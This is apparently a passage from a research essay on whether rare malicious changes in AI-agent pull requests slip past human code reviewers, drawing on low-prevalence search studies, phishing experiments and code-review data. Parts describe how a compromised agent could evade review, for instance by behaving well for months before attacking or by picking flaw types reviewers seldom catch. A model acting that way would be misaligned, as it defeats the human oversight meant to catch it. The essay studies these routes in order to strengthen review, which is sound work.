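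Other results also suggest that habit plays a limited part. Wolfe and Van Wert ran a baggage search in which 98% of the bags held a target, so that "yes" became the routine answer. False alarms rose, as expected from a shift in criterion, but people did not answer "yes" any faster. In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering too quickly, but misses remained fairly common. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people might have responded to the penalty by starting each search later instead of searching longer.

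Hasty key presses are probably the least important of the four causes in code review. Approving a pull request takes several steps, and a reviewer with second thoughts can usually raise them before anyone merges it. A reviewer might still approve a long series of changes without really considering them, but a chance to correct the answer would not help there, because the reviewer has failed to search or to judge.

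### Why feedback matters

Rarity can also make people more willing to report a target, the opposite of the effect described so far. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning people that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to be consistent prevented this.

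Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, which means that people widen a category when examples of it become scarce. They found the same effect with threatening faces and with written proposals for scientific studies. Participants acting as an ethics board judged 240 proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones when clearly unethical proposals became rare. This task is more like code review than a search for tools is, because participants had to read each proposal and decide whether something was wrong with it.

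*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback determines which of two seemingly contradictory effects occurs, the low-prevalence effect or concept change. The study repeated the dot experiment, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more dots blue when they got no feedback. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had already done the task with feedback did not widen the category afterwards.

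Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can observe about their own responses. Without feedback, people notice only that they are saying "yes" less often than before. They may suspect they have become too strict and loosen their criterion. With feedback, they can see which kind of mistake they are making. If someone gets 10% of targets and 10% of harmless items wrong, and half of 1,000 items are targets, they make 50 misses and 50 false alarms. If only ten are targets, they make one miss and 99 false alarms, and a natural response is to say "yes" less often.

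Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis of visual search also found a larger shift in criterion in experiments with feedback after every answer than in those with none. The difference was about 0.97 standard deviations, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). The average shift across all experiments was 1.80, so a substantial part of it may come from feedback that real inspectors seldom get. Summaries after a whole block of searches had no detectable effect, but all six of those results came from a single publication.

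Some recent experiments found no reliable rise in misses when people received no feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a T among Ls, with a target in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but raised more false alarms.

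Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested professionals as well. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical specialists, most of them laboratory technologists, to pick out abnormal white blood cells, and cut the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20% without telling them. With feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal, though the specialists changed less than the novices. Neither group changed reliably without feedback.

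People can miss rare targets more often even without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers no feedback but told them how common tools would be, and the volunteers still missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. The radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic had no immediate feedback either, but they knew from experience that cancer is rare in screening. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe also say that people can become stricter either because feedback shows them that targets are rare or because they already know it. In their experiment, specialists who began without feedback were stricter than the ideal from the start, perhaps because of what they were used to at work.

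### What code reviewers learn about their mistakes

Reviewers seldom find out that they have approved a malicious change, but most know that sabotage is rare. If they didn't, the experiments without feedback would suggest little or no rise in misses, and reviewers might even count more things as suspicious. Reviewers have also never worked through a period in which half of the changes were malicious, so they would not notice a fall in their own reports and try to make up for it. This makes them more like the radiologists than the students judging dots.

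The feedback reviewers do get is one-sided. A reviewer who questions a harmless change learns from the author's explanation that the suspicion was unfounded, but one who approves a backdoor usually hears nothing. Nearly every mistake reviewers hear about is therefore a false alarm, which on Lyu and colleagues' account should make them stricter about what they flag. None of these experiments tested feedback of this kind, though, and Lyu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback were unknown. What people believe about their mistakes can affect what they report. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, bad feedback made participants more willing to report a target.

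Rarity probably makes reviewers more reluctant to flag code as malicious, but by less than in experiments that tell participants whether each answer was right. Caruso and colleagues warn that such experiments may exaggerate the effect in many real searches. Feedback during training could also have a lasting effect. Novices who had classified blood cells with feedback remained reluctant to call cells abnormal after the feedback stopped, even though half of the cells were abnormal again. A course that marked every answer on a realistic queue of almost entirely harmless pull requests might therefore teach reviewers to approve too readily.

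## Does the effect carry over from images to email and code?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people looking at pictures. Experiments with written material are closer to code review, and the most relevant ones come from computer security, where researchers have varied how often attacks appear among ordinary emails and alerts.

### Rare attacks in an inbox

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated office job handling emails that contained sensitive personal information. Each person worked through 300 emails at their own pace, and 1%, 5% or 20% of them were attacks. The attacks were either phishing emails, which trick people into giving away information or access, or emails with malicious attachments. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate,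 much as it did in the airport game.

The experiment had only thirty participants, and each person in the 1% group saw only three attacks. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for rare attacks depends on about 30 emails. We also can't infer much about still lower rates from a curve through three points. Half of the 20 practice emails were attacks, so everyone had reason to be suspicious at the start. Those who then saw very few attacks seem to have relaxed within about an hour.

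Sawyer and Hancock call the consequence a "prevalence paradox". When an automatic filter removes more of the attacks, those that remain are rarer, and people become more likely to miss each one. Suppose an inbox receives 1,000 emails, 200 of them attacks, and its owner misses 10% of the attacks, so 20 succeed. A new filter then removes 190 attacks, which leaves 10 among 810 emails, or about 1%. If the owner still missed 10%, one attack would succeed. If rarity pushes the miss rate up to 40%, four will. (These figures are invented.)

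The filter is still well worth having, since four successful attacks are better than 20. It would do harm only if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the number of attacks fell. That seems unlikely, because in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, a fivefold drop in prevalence did not quite double the miss rate. The paradox is mainly a reason to doubt that people will catch the attacks that get past the filter as reliably as they caught attacks before. Those attacks may also be the best disguised, which would make them harder to catch even if they were common. Both points apply to software projects that scan pull requests before anyone reads them.

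Sawyer (2015) had already reported in a doctoral dissertation that people were more accurate in simulated driving and battlefield tasks when targets were common. It also included a cyberattack task, but this may be the same email experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

### Phishing and security alerts

*So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) also found that people could do worse when phishing was rare. Low prevalence reduced their sensitivity, whereas in picture searches it mainly makes the criterion stricter.

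One possible reason is that people need practice to recognise a phishing email, whereas everybody knows what a hammer looks like before the experiment starts. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, found that people became more sensitive to phishing when they saw more of it in training. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a similar result from 2012, when Dutt and colleagues trained people on security alerts. When both groups were later tested on a set with 32% real attacks, those who had trained with 52% caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than those who had trained with 12%. If malicious code is like this, its rarity could make reviewers reluctant to report it and also give them few examples to learn from.

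Sarno and Neider's participants performed close to chance in all three experiments, however common phishing was, and they were overconfident in their performance. Rarity can't make detection much worse when people can hardly recognise the target. The same would be true of a backdoor disguised so well that reviewers almost never recognise it.

The 2023 study of security alerts found no clear low-prevalence effect. The researchers asked 51 people, mostly students, to act as junior analysts and judge 50 alerts each. Every alert concerned someone who had apparently logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time. Participants either passed the alert to a senior analyst or dismissed it as harmless, for instance because the person was using software that disguises their location. Real attacks made up half of the alerts for one group and 14% for the other. The first group caught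 78% of the attacks on average and the second caught 69%, but the medians were 83% and 86%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers did find that median precision, the share of reported alerts that were real attacks, fell from 80% to 33%. Most of this drop follows from attacks making up a smaller share of the alerts, rather than from worse judgement. Someone who catches 78% of attacks and wrongly reports 20% of harmless alerts will have a precision of 80% when half of the alerts are attacks and 39% when 14% are.

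The researchers suggest that people start to miss more attacks only when attacks are very rare, since Sawyer and Hancock saw their effect at 1%. There are at least two other explanations. Participants got no feedback during the main task, and several of the experiments on dots, letters and blood cells found no rise in misses without feedback. Each person in the second group also saw only seven attacks, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

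The group with fewer attacks took longer over each alert, 21.4 seconds against 15.6. Sawyer and Hancock's participants were also slowest when attacks were rarest. This is the opposite of what happens in picture searches. Harmless alerts may take longer to judge because the reader has to find the innocent explanation. But early stopping, one of the main causes of misses in picture searches, has not yet shown up in these reading tasks.

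Time pressure might bring it back. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 people watch a scrolling list of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key whenever the newest entry matched one already on the screen. The list moved at one of two speeds, and matches were either common or rare. These are the shares of matches that people caught:

| Time between updates | Match in 20% of updates | Match in 5% of updates |
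|---|---|---|
| **7.5 seconds** | 89% | 89% |
| **3.75 seconds** | 77% | 56% |

Rarity lowered performance by 21 percentage points at the faster speed but made no difference at the slower one. Each of the four conditions had only six people, and the evidence that speed changed the effect of rarity fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). A diff also stays in view, unlike these entries. Still, the result suggests that rare malicious code is a bigger problem for a team with a long queue and little time than for one that can read slowly.

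### What studies of code review have measured

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how often the code given to reviewers contains flaws. So the claim that reviewers miss a larger share of malicious changes because those changes are rare is an inference from other tasks.

Such an experiment would take a lot of reviewing time. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a phishing study that used equal numbers of real and fake emails, notes that realistic rates are hard to achieve because participants would have to judge many more emails. Code takes much longer to read than email. Suppose researchers gave each developer 20 changes to review and then one malicious change, and varied only whether the first 20 included other malicious ones. They would need about 170 developers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 65%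 to 50%. At ten minutes per change, this comes to nearly 1,200 hours of reviewing.

The existing studies address a more basic question, which is how often reviewers overlook security flaws at all. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review one change each to a program for managing staff holidays. The change failed to check what users typed in, which created one of two vulnerabilities. In one version, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could add commands of their own. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. In the other, an employee could buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money instead of paying it.

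Reviewers found the SQL injection in 52 of 80 cases (65%) and the negative-number flaw in only 14 of 66 (21%). Both flaws were visible in the code and easy to fix. The main difference was that SQL injection has a familiar pattern, and many reviewers who found it said it was common and easy to notice.

Every change in this experiment contained a vulnerability, but the participants didn't know that, and they presumably brought the expectations they had formed at work. Braz and colleagues then told them that the code was vulnerable, which in effect raised the expected prevalence to 100%. Of the 80 people who had missed the flaw, only 20 now found it, and some of them may have done so just because they looked again. Low expectations could therefore account for at most a quarter of these misses, and most of the rest probably came from not recognising the flaw.

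Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved one that came to light later. The kind of flaw made an enormous difference:

| Kind of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review |
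|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource after use | 71 | 4 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

These numbers aren't true miss rates, because Paul and colleagues collected the two groups of reviews in different ways, and neither includes flaws that nobody has discovered. But the differences are too large to come from the method alone. Reviewers usually caught flaws they could recognise from a few lines, and missed those that required running the program or understanding a large part of it.

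The table also suggests that rarity can't fully explain why reviewers miss flaws. Reviewers caught 11% of input-checking flaws and 79% of incorrect calculations, though the two were about equally common in the sample, with 81 and 82 cases. How hard a flaw is to see in a diff seems to matter far more than how common that type of flaw is. An attacker hiding a backdoor can therefore choose a type that reviewers rarely catch.

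Paul and colleagues were surprised to find that reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw. Years of harmless code may have made them relax, or the project may have given its hardest changes to its most experienced people. Braz and colleagues found something close to the reverse, that people who reviewed code more often were more likely to spot the vulnerability. Neither study therefore settles whether routine reviewing dulls attention to security.

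### Silent defects in an agent's code

The study closest to checking an AI agent's work is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers observed 36 people who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning a mistake that the checks did not detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

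Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They left in the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they had rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar problem with agents that operate a web browser. A new display helped people find errors faster, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

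Dissanayake and colleagues' participants went beyond running the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35. In one task, the program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. In five of the 35 cases, participants had the revealing result but didn't understand it.

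Two thirds of the tasks in this study had a defect, so defects were not rare, but the results hint at how a run of good code might affect reviewers. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, and the evidence is no stronger than that, because the second figure comes from six people. Participants also did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. But if a single piece of good code really can undo the alertness that a failure produces, a reviewer who has just approved 200 harmless changes is unlikely to be very alert.

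### How far the comparison with inspection holds

A stricter criterion is the part of the low-prevalence effect most likely to carry over to code, because it comes from expectations and the consequences of errors, not from anything specific to images. Reviewers know that nearly everything in their queue is harmless, so when a line looks slightly odd, an honest mistake or an unusual style is almost always the better explanation. A sensible reviewer will therefore approve some malicious lines that would have looked damning in a collection of known attacks.

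The case for early stopping is weaker because people worked slowly in the email and alert experiments. Still, some evidence suggests that attention runs out during a review. In *First Come First Served (2022)*, reviewers looked at a change with two planted bugs in different files. They found one bug in 34 of 56 reviews when its file came first and in 18 of 50 when it came last. File order made no significant difference to how often they found the other bug. Dissanayake and colleagues also report that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

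Code reviewers habitually approve, just as people searching for rare tools habitually answer "no." The reviewers' habit comes more from trust than from hasty key presses. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." An agent that writes good code nearly all the time gives its reviewers good reason to stop checking too, and for ordinary bugs they may be right to. But its record is much weaker evidence that it won't carry out an attack planned to follow months of good work.

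Unlike a gun, malicious code has no fixed visual template. A backdoor can be a missing check, an altered number or a call to the wrong function. The experiment with SQL injection suggests that reviewers nevertheless have templates for textbook flaws, which they find much more often, so weaker search guidance could still make them miss more of those flaws. Malicious code without a familiar pattern has few features to guide a search even when it is common, so its miss rate would start high and have less room to rise.

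Unlike an X-ray, code can be run, so a test can expose harm however bored the reviewer is. But someone has to think of the right test, and a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger will pass all the others. Passing tests can also give reviewers false confidence. One participant in the silent-defect study ran the test cases and the supplied checks and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

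A project can ask several people to review the same change. If two reviewers each missed 40% of malicious changes independently, only 16% would get past both. But their misses will be related, because both find the same flaws hard to see and both expect the code to be harmless. In Chromium OS, the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a review caught the flaw.

Reviewers also get much less feedback than most laboratory volunteers, which probably makes the effect smaller for them. These differences are good reason to doubt that the laboratory's figures apply to code, but weaker reason to think the effect disappears, because most of them don't change what reviewers expect.

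### Whether ordinary bugs keep reviewers alert

One objection to the comparison is that code reviewers don't face rare targets. They find bugs every day, so they get constant practice at looking for problems and reporting them, unlike a screener who sees a gun once in a career.

The two-letter search and the airport game suggest that people adjust to the rate of each kind of target separately. A reviewer practiced at finding bugs could therefore still be poor at noticing sabotage.

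Braz and colleagues' experiment suggests the same for code. They had also planted an ordinary bug in the change, and 76 of the 146 participants found it. Those who did were no more likely than the others to find the vulnerability. Eight people who never found the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Finding one problem may have convinced them that they were done.

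How much this matters depends on how the attacker disguises the change. A bugdoor looks like an ordinary mistake, and a reviewer can stop it by treating it as one. For example, a reviewer who asks the author to add a missing length check removes the backdoor without suspecting anybody, although this doesn't count as a hit under the strict definition. Missing length checks are common, so the rarity of malicious ones should do little harm. However, a hidden function that grants access to anyone with the right password may contain no bug to correct, and the reviewer has to ask why it is there. Reviewers have far less practice at asking that, so if the low-prevalence effect occurs in code review, it should be strongest for changes of this sort.

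## How many malicious changes would get through a flood of machine-written pull requests?

The number of malicious changes that end up in software depends on how many arrive, how many of them reviewers read, and how often those reviewers recognise them as malicious. GitHub publishes figures on how many pull requests agents write. Studies disagree about how many of these pull requests people read, and nobody knows how many are malicious. A rough estimate is still useful for comparing the low-prevalence effect with the other ways a malicious change can get through.

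### The volume of agent-authored pull requests

In September 2026, AI agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests on GitHub, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same months. These figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), which EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) summarises. The true numbers are probably higher, since GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. Each agent pull request may also give a reviewer more to check, since 87% of them changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026).

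An independent tracker, Amplifying's *Languages*, detects agents in a smaller share of pull requests, 30.1% across 32 programming languages, but it misses agents that work under a developer's own name. Its daily counts show that agents open only 2.3% fewer pull requests on weekend days than on weekdays, although many reviewers presumably take the weekend off.

Reading all 110 million pull requests at ten minutes each would take about 18 million hours, or a month's full-time work for roughly 115,000 people. That is an enormous job but a possible one. However, the reviewers and the pull requests are not in the same organizations, and an open-source project with two volunteers can't borrow reviewers from a bank.

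### How many of them people read

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents for public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (similar to bookmarks). Of these, 61% had received no review of any kind. But in projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, only 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the humans'. In the remaining projects, the figure for agents works out to 74%. Whether a pull request gets reviewed therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote it.

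Duma and colleagues also count reviews by AI tools. Separating those from human reviews gives a different picture:

| Pull requests | Number | No review | Review by AI only | At least one human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent-authored, all projects** | 33,596 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| **Agent-authored, shared projects** | 9,616 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| **Human-written, shared projects** | 5,574 | 35% | 35% | 31% |

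In the shared projects, people reviewed almost the same share of the agents' pull requests as of human-written ones, and AI reviewers account for the agents' apparent advantage. Some of the human reviews involved little evaluation. About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' work in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of the comments on human-written work. Duma and colleagues' separate "human review" category includes remarks as brief as "thanks".

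A developer can read a diff and merge it without leaving a trace, so a missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, found no comments or discussion on 70% of 7,191 agent-authored pull requests to popular Python projects. Nearly all of the ones without discussion that projects had closed came from OpenAI's Codex, and projects had merged 95.7% of those. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected by hand 364 merged pull requests that had some human comment. In 79% they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked the agent for a revision or corrected the code directly. The records don't show whether the code was already good enough or the reviewers didn't look very hard.

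Much of this evidence is also old for a practice that changes so fast. Duma and colleagues used AIDev, which Li et al. (2026) assembled from 116,211 repositories, and AIDev's sample from popular projects ends in July 2025. By early 2026, the share of merges without human review had fallen to the 14% that Agarwal and colleagues reported, which suggests that people now read about 86% of the agent-authored changes they merge.

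That 86% is hard to reconcile with the 30% in the table, and the passage of time can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also disagree about human-written changes, where the share without human review was a steady 14% in one and 69% in the other. They drew on different projects, and Agarwal and colleagues count only merged pull requests, while Duma and colleagues include those that projects rejected or left open. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it is also arguably reviewing their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than humans' do, depending on whether this developer counts as an independent reviewer. It is therefore safer to treat 86% as optimistic.

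### Whether reviewers relax with experience

More people may be reviewing agents' work while each reviews it less carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-authored pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. They asked for changes less often and put 22% less effort into comments on particular lines. Their reviews also took much longer to arrive, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a sign of longer queues and less time spent inspecting the code.

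The typical pull request did not get smaller, so size doesn't explain the rise in approvals. Nor had reviewers simply become more lenient, since the approval rate for human-written work in the same projects fell over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approvals, which remained after allowing for the date and size of each change. However, only 65% of reviewers moved in that direction, and approval of human-written work showed no trend rather than falling. The two studies may also overlap in their data, since much of this research uses AIDev.

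Agarwal and colleagues' result and Yu and colleagues' result could both be right, because the two studies measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues present the results as opposites, since Yu and colleagues' suggests that oversight is weakening and their own suggests that it is recovering. But Agarwal and colleagues ask whether anyone reviewed a change before the merge, while Yu and colleagues ask how the same person's reviews change over time. A project might start to require a human review for every agent-authored change and end up with reviewers who skim. One practitioner whom Agarwal and colleagues quote says of engineers with 200 such pull requests to review in a few weeks that "they're skimming, not reading". That is an opinion, not a measurement, but it describes how coverage could rise while the hit rate falls.

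A higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers miss more flawed changes. Experienced reviewers may have learned which jobs an agent does well and may give it only those, so more of its work would deserve approval. To find out, researchers would have to check how many of the approved changes were flawed, and these results don't include that.

### How often agents' code contains flaws

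Agents' code contains plenty of ordinary flaws, but probably no more than human code does. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched the code in 8,933 pull requests for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent-written pull requests and 4.6% of human-written ones. Rates for individual agents ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose typical pull request was also several times longer than the others'.

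*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from humans. The agents' changes were about as likely as the humans' to introduce a bug, or somewhat less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant.

Other methods give very different rates. For *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known types of weakness, on 675 agent-authored pull requests that dealt with security. Semgrep raised at least one new warning for 15.4% of them. More than a third of the warnings concerned text-matching rules slow enough that an attacker could use them to stall the software. Hasan and colleagues also ran Semgrep, on 4,762 silent pull requests of all kinds, and found that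 98.5% left the number of weaknesses unchanged. Some flaws don't show up in that figure, because a change that removes one weakness and adds another leaves the total the same.

None of these studies measures how many changes are malicious. The scanners detect known patterns and can't distinguish sabotage from careless mistakes, and a backdoor that consists of a subtly wrong condition may not match any pattern. The best-known attack, the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, shows that some attackers will spend years earning a project's trust, but it can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are, because an unknown number may have gone unnoticed.

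Even if only one in a million agent-authored pull requests on GitHub had been malicious, there would have been 110 in September, although hardly any reviewer would ever see one.

### An illustration with five malicious changes

Suppose that agents submit 5,000 pull requests to a company, that five of them are malicious, and that people read 86% of all the changes. Suppose also that they catch either 93% or 70% of the malicious changes they read. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's volunteers, who searched pictures for tools, found 93% of them when tools were common and 70% when they were rare. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the number of malicious changes is invented and the hit rates come from people looking at pictures.

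If M is the number of malicious changes, r the share of changes that people read and h the hit rate, then

expected number that get through = M × (1 − r × h)

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (r × h)^M

The second formula assumes that catching one malicious change doesn't affect the chance of catching another. With a hit rate of 93%, reviewers stop each malicious change with probability 0.86 × 0.93, or about 80%. On average, one of the five gets through, and the chance that at least one does is 67%. With a hit rate of 70%, about two get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 92%.

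The low-prevalence effect therefore doubles the number that get through in this example. It more than quadruples the number that reviewers read and miss, from 0.3 to 1.3, but another 0.7 get through in both cases because nobody reads them. Here is what happens when one of the other inputs changes:

| | Expected to get through (93% hit rate) | Chance of at least one | Expected to get through (70% hit rate) | Chance of at least one |
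|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting example** | 1.0 | 67% | 2.0 | 92% |
| **People read every change** | 0.4 | 30% | 1.5 | 83% |
| **People read half** | 2.7 | 98% | 3.3 | over 99% |
| **People read 30%** | 3.6 | over 99% | 4.0 | over 99% |
| **Only one malicious change** | 0.2 | 20% | 0.4 | 40% |
| **Ten malicious changes** | 2.0 | 89% | 4.0 | 99% |

Coverage can matter as much as the low-prevalence effect. If reviewers kept their 93% hit rate but read only 65% of the changes instead of 86%, about two malicious changes would get through, as many as if they read 86% with the effect at full strength. If they read only 30%, as in Duma and colleagues' shared projects, the effect would add 0.35 to the 3.6 that get through anyway. For a team that leaves most changes unread, reading more of them would therefore help more than countering the effect.

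The hit rates may be too high. Five in 5,000 is a prevalence of 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest in that experiment. If the miss rate kept rising at the same pace with every tenfold drop in prevalence, it would reach about 44%, and 2.6 malicious changes would get through. Code may also be harder to judge than pictures of tools. Braz and colleagues' reviewers found 65% of the textbook vulnerabilities and 21% of the unfamiliar ones. With these hit rates, 2.2 of the five malicious changes would get through if the flaws were textbook ones, and 4.1 if they were unfamiliar. That difference is nearly twice as large as the one rarity made in the starting example.

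If Kraishan's 2.9% applied here, a malicious change that imitates an ordinary mistake would be hidden among about 145 pull requests containing a pattern that looks like a security weakness. An automatic scanner could remove some of the five malicious changes before anyone reads them, but reviewers might then miss a larger share of the remaining ones because of the prevalence paradox.

### Repeated attempts and related misses

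An attacker usually needs only one success. In the starting example, a single malicious change has a 20% or 40% chance of getting through, so an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% or 99% chance, respectively, of at least one success. Even if reviewers stopped 99% of attempts, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

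Human attackers can't always keep trying, because a failed attempt may expose an account that took years to build. This risk may limit attacks through an agent less. Developers are used to agents making mistakes, so they may correct a malicious change and give the same agent its next task. If one compromised model writes code for many companies, a company that catches it may have no quick way to warn the others.

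However, the attempts may not be independent. If all five malicious changes use the same trick, reviewers might recognise all of them or none. In that extreme case, the expected number that get through stays the same, but the chance that at least one gets through falls to 20% or 40%. The chance that all five get through rises to the same 20% or 40%, from 1% or less when detections are independent.

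If detections are independent, reviewers have at least a 99% chance of catching one or more of the five, even with the lower hit rate. A team that then re-examines everything else from the same agent might find the others. But this works only if the reviewer realises that the change was malicious. A reviewer who mistakes it for a bug and asks for a correction will stop that change but learn nothing about the other four.

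The example also assumes that people are as likely to read a malicious change as a harmless one. But an attacker could choose projects where hardly anyone reviews anything, and a careful team might always read changes to its login code. The average coverage across GitHub is a poor estimate for either case.

### When checking stops paying

A reviewer also has to decide how long to spend on each change. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person should check an AI system's work to lose as little time as possible overall, counting the damage from missed defects as lost time. The model builds on the search theory of the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who worked out in the 1940s and 1950s how to divide limited search effort between places where a target might be.

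Suppose that a piece of work contains a defect with probability q, and that someone who checks it would need κ minutes on average to find a defect that is there. If the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long they have already looked, the probability of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Let R be the time it takes to repair a defect that the checker finds, and c the time that a missed defect eventually costs somebody. The expected total cost in minutes is then

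V + q × s(V) × R + q × (1 − s(V)) × c

The first minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of about q/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q is above a threshold that Lijo calls q†:

q† = κ / (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best time to spend is

V = κ × ln(q / q†)

In Lijo's example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, and costs 600 minutes if it escapes. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. These are the results for different error rates:

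| Share of work with a defect | Best checking time | Share of defects missed | Defects missed per 1,000 pieces of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Lijo points out the constant 8.5 in the last column. Above the threshold, a more reliable AI system saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of defects that escape, because the person checks less as the system improves. By the same formulas, the share of defects missed rises steeply as defects become rarer. This low-prevalence effect occurs even though the person makes no mistakes of judgement. A shorter search can be the best response to rare targets, as can a stricter criterion.

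The model also estimates the time lost by misjudging how often an AI system errs. Someone who believes that the system errs ten times less often than it does will check too little. When defects are common enough that this person still checks a little, they save about 12 minutes on each piece of work but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed defects are counted. Someone who believes the system errs ten times more often than it does loses only 7 minutes. If Yu and colleagues' reviewers came to trust agents more than the code deserved, their faster approvals could also lose more time than they save. Lijo tested two of the model's predictions, but only on AI reviewers, so the model remains theoretical for people.

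### Why an average error rate misleads

Lijo's threshold depends on how much harm a missed defect does, and 600 minutes is a reasonable figure for an ordinary bug but not for a backdoor. An error rate below 0.85% is therefore not enough reason to stop reviewing an agent's code.

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's changes contain an ordinary bug that does damage equal to 10 hours of work, and one change in 100,000 contains a backdoor that does damage equal to 500,000 hours ($50 million at $100 an hour). Per 1,000 changes, the expected losses are 50 hours from bugs and 5,000 hours from backdoors. The backdoors are 500 times rarer than the bugs but do 100 times as much total expected damage. They raise the agent's overall error rate only from 0.5% to 0.501%.

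A reviewer who knows only that error rate, and who thinks of defects as ordinary bugs, would conclude that checking is no longer worthwhile. Including the backdoors barely changes the error rate, but it raises the average cost of a defect enough to lower the threshold from 0.85% to about 0.008%, which makes checking clearly worthwhile.

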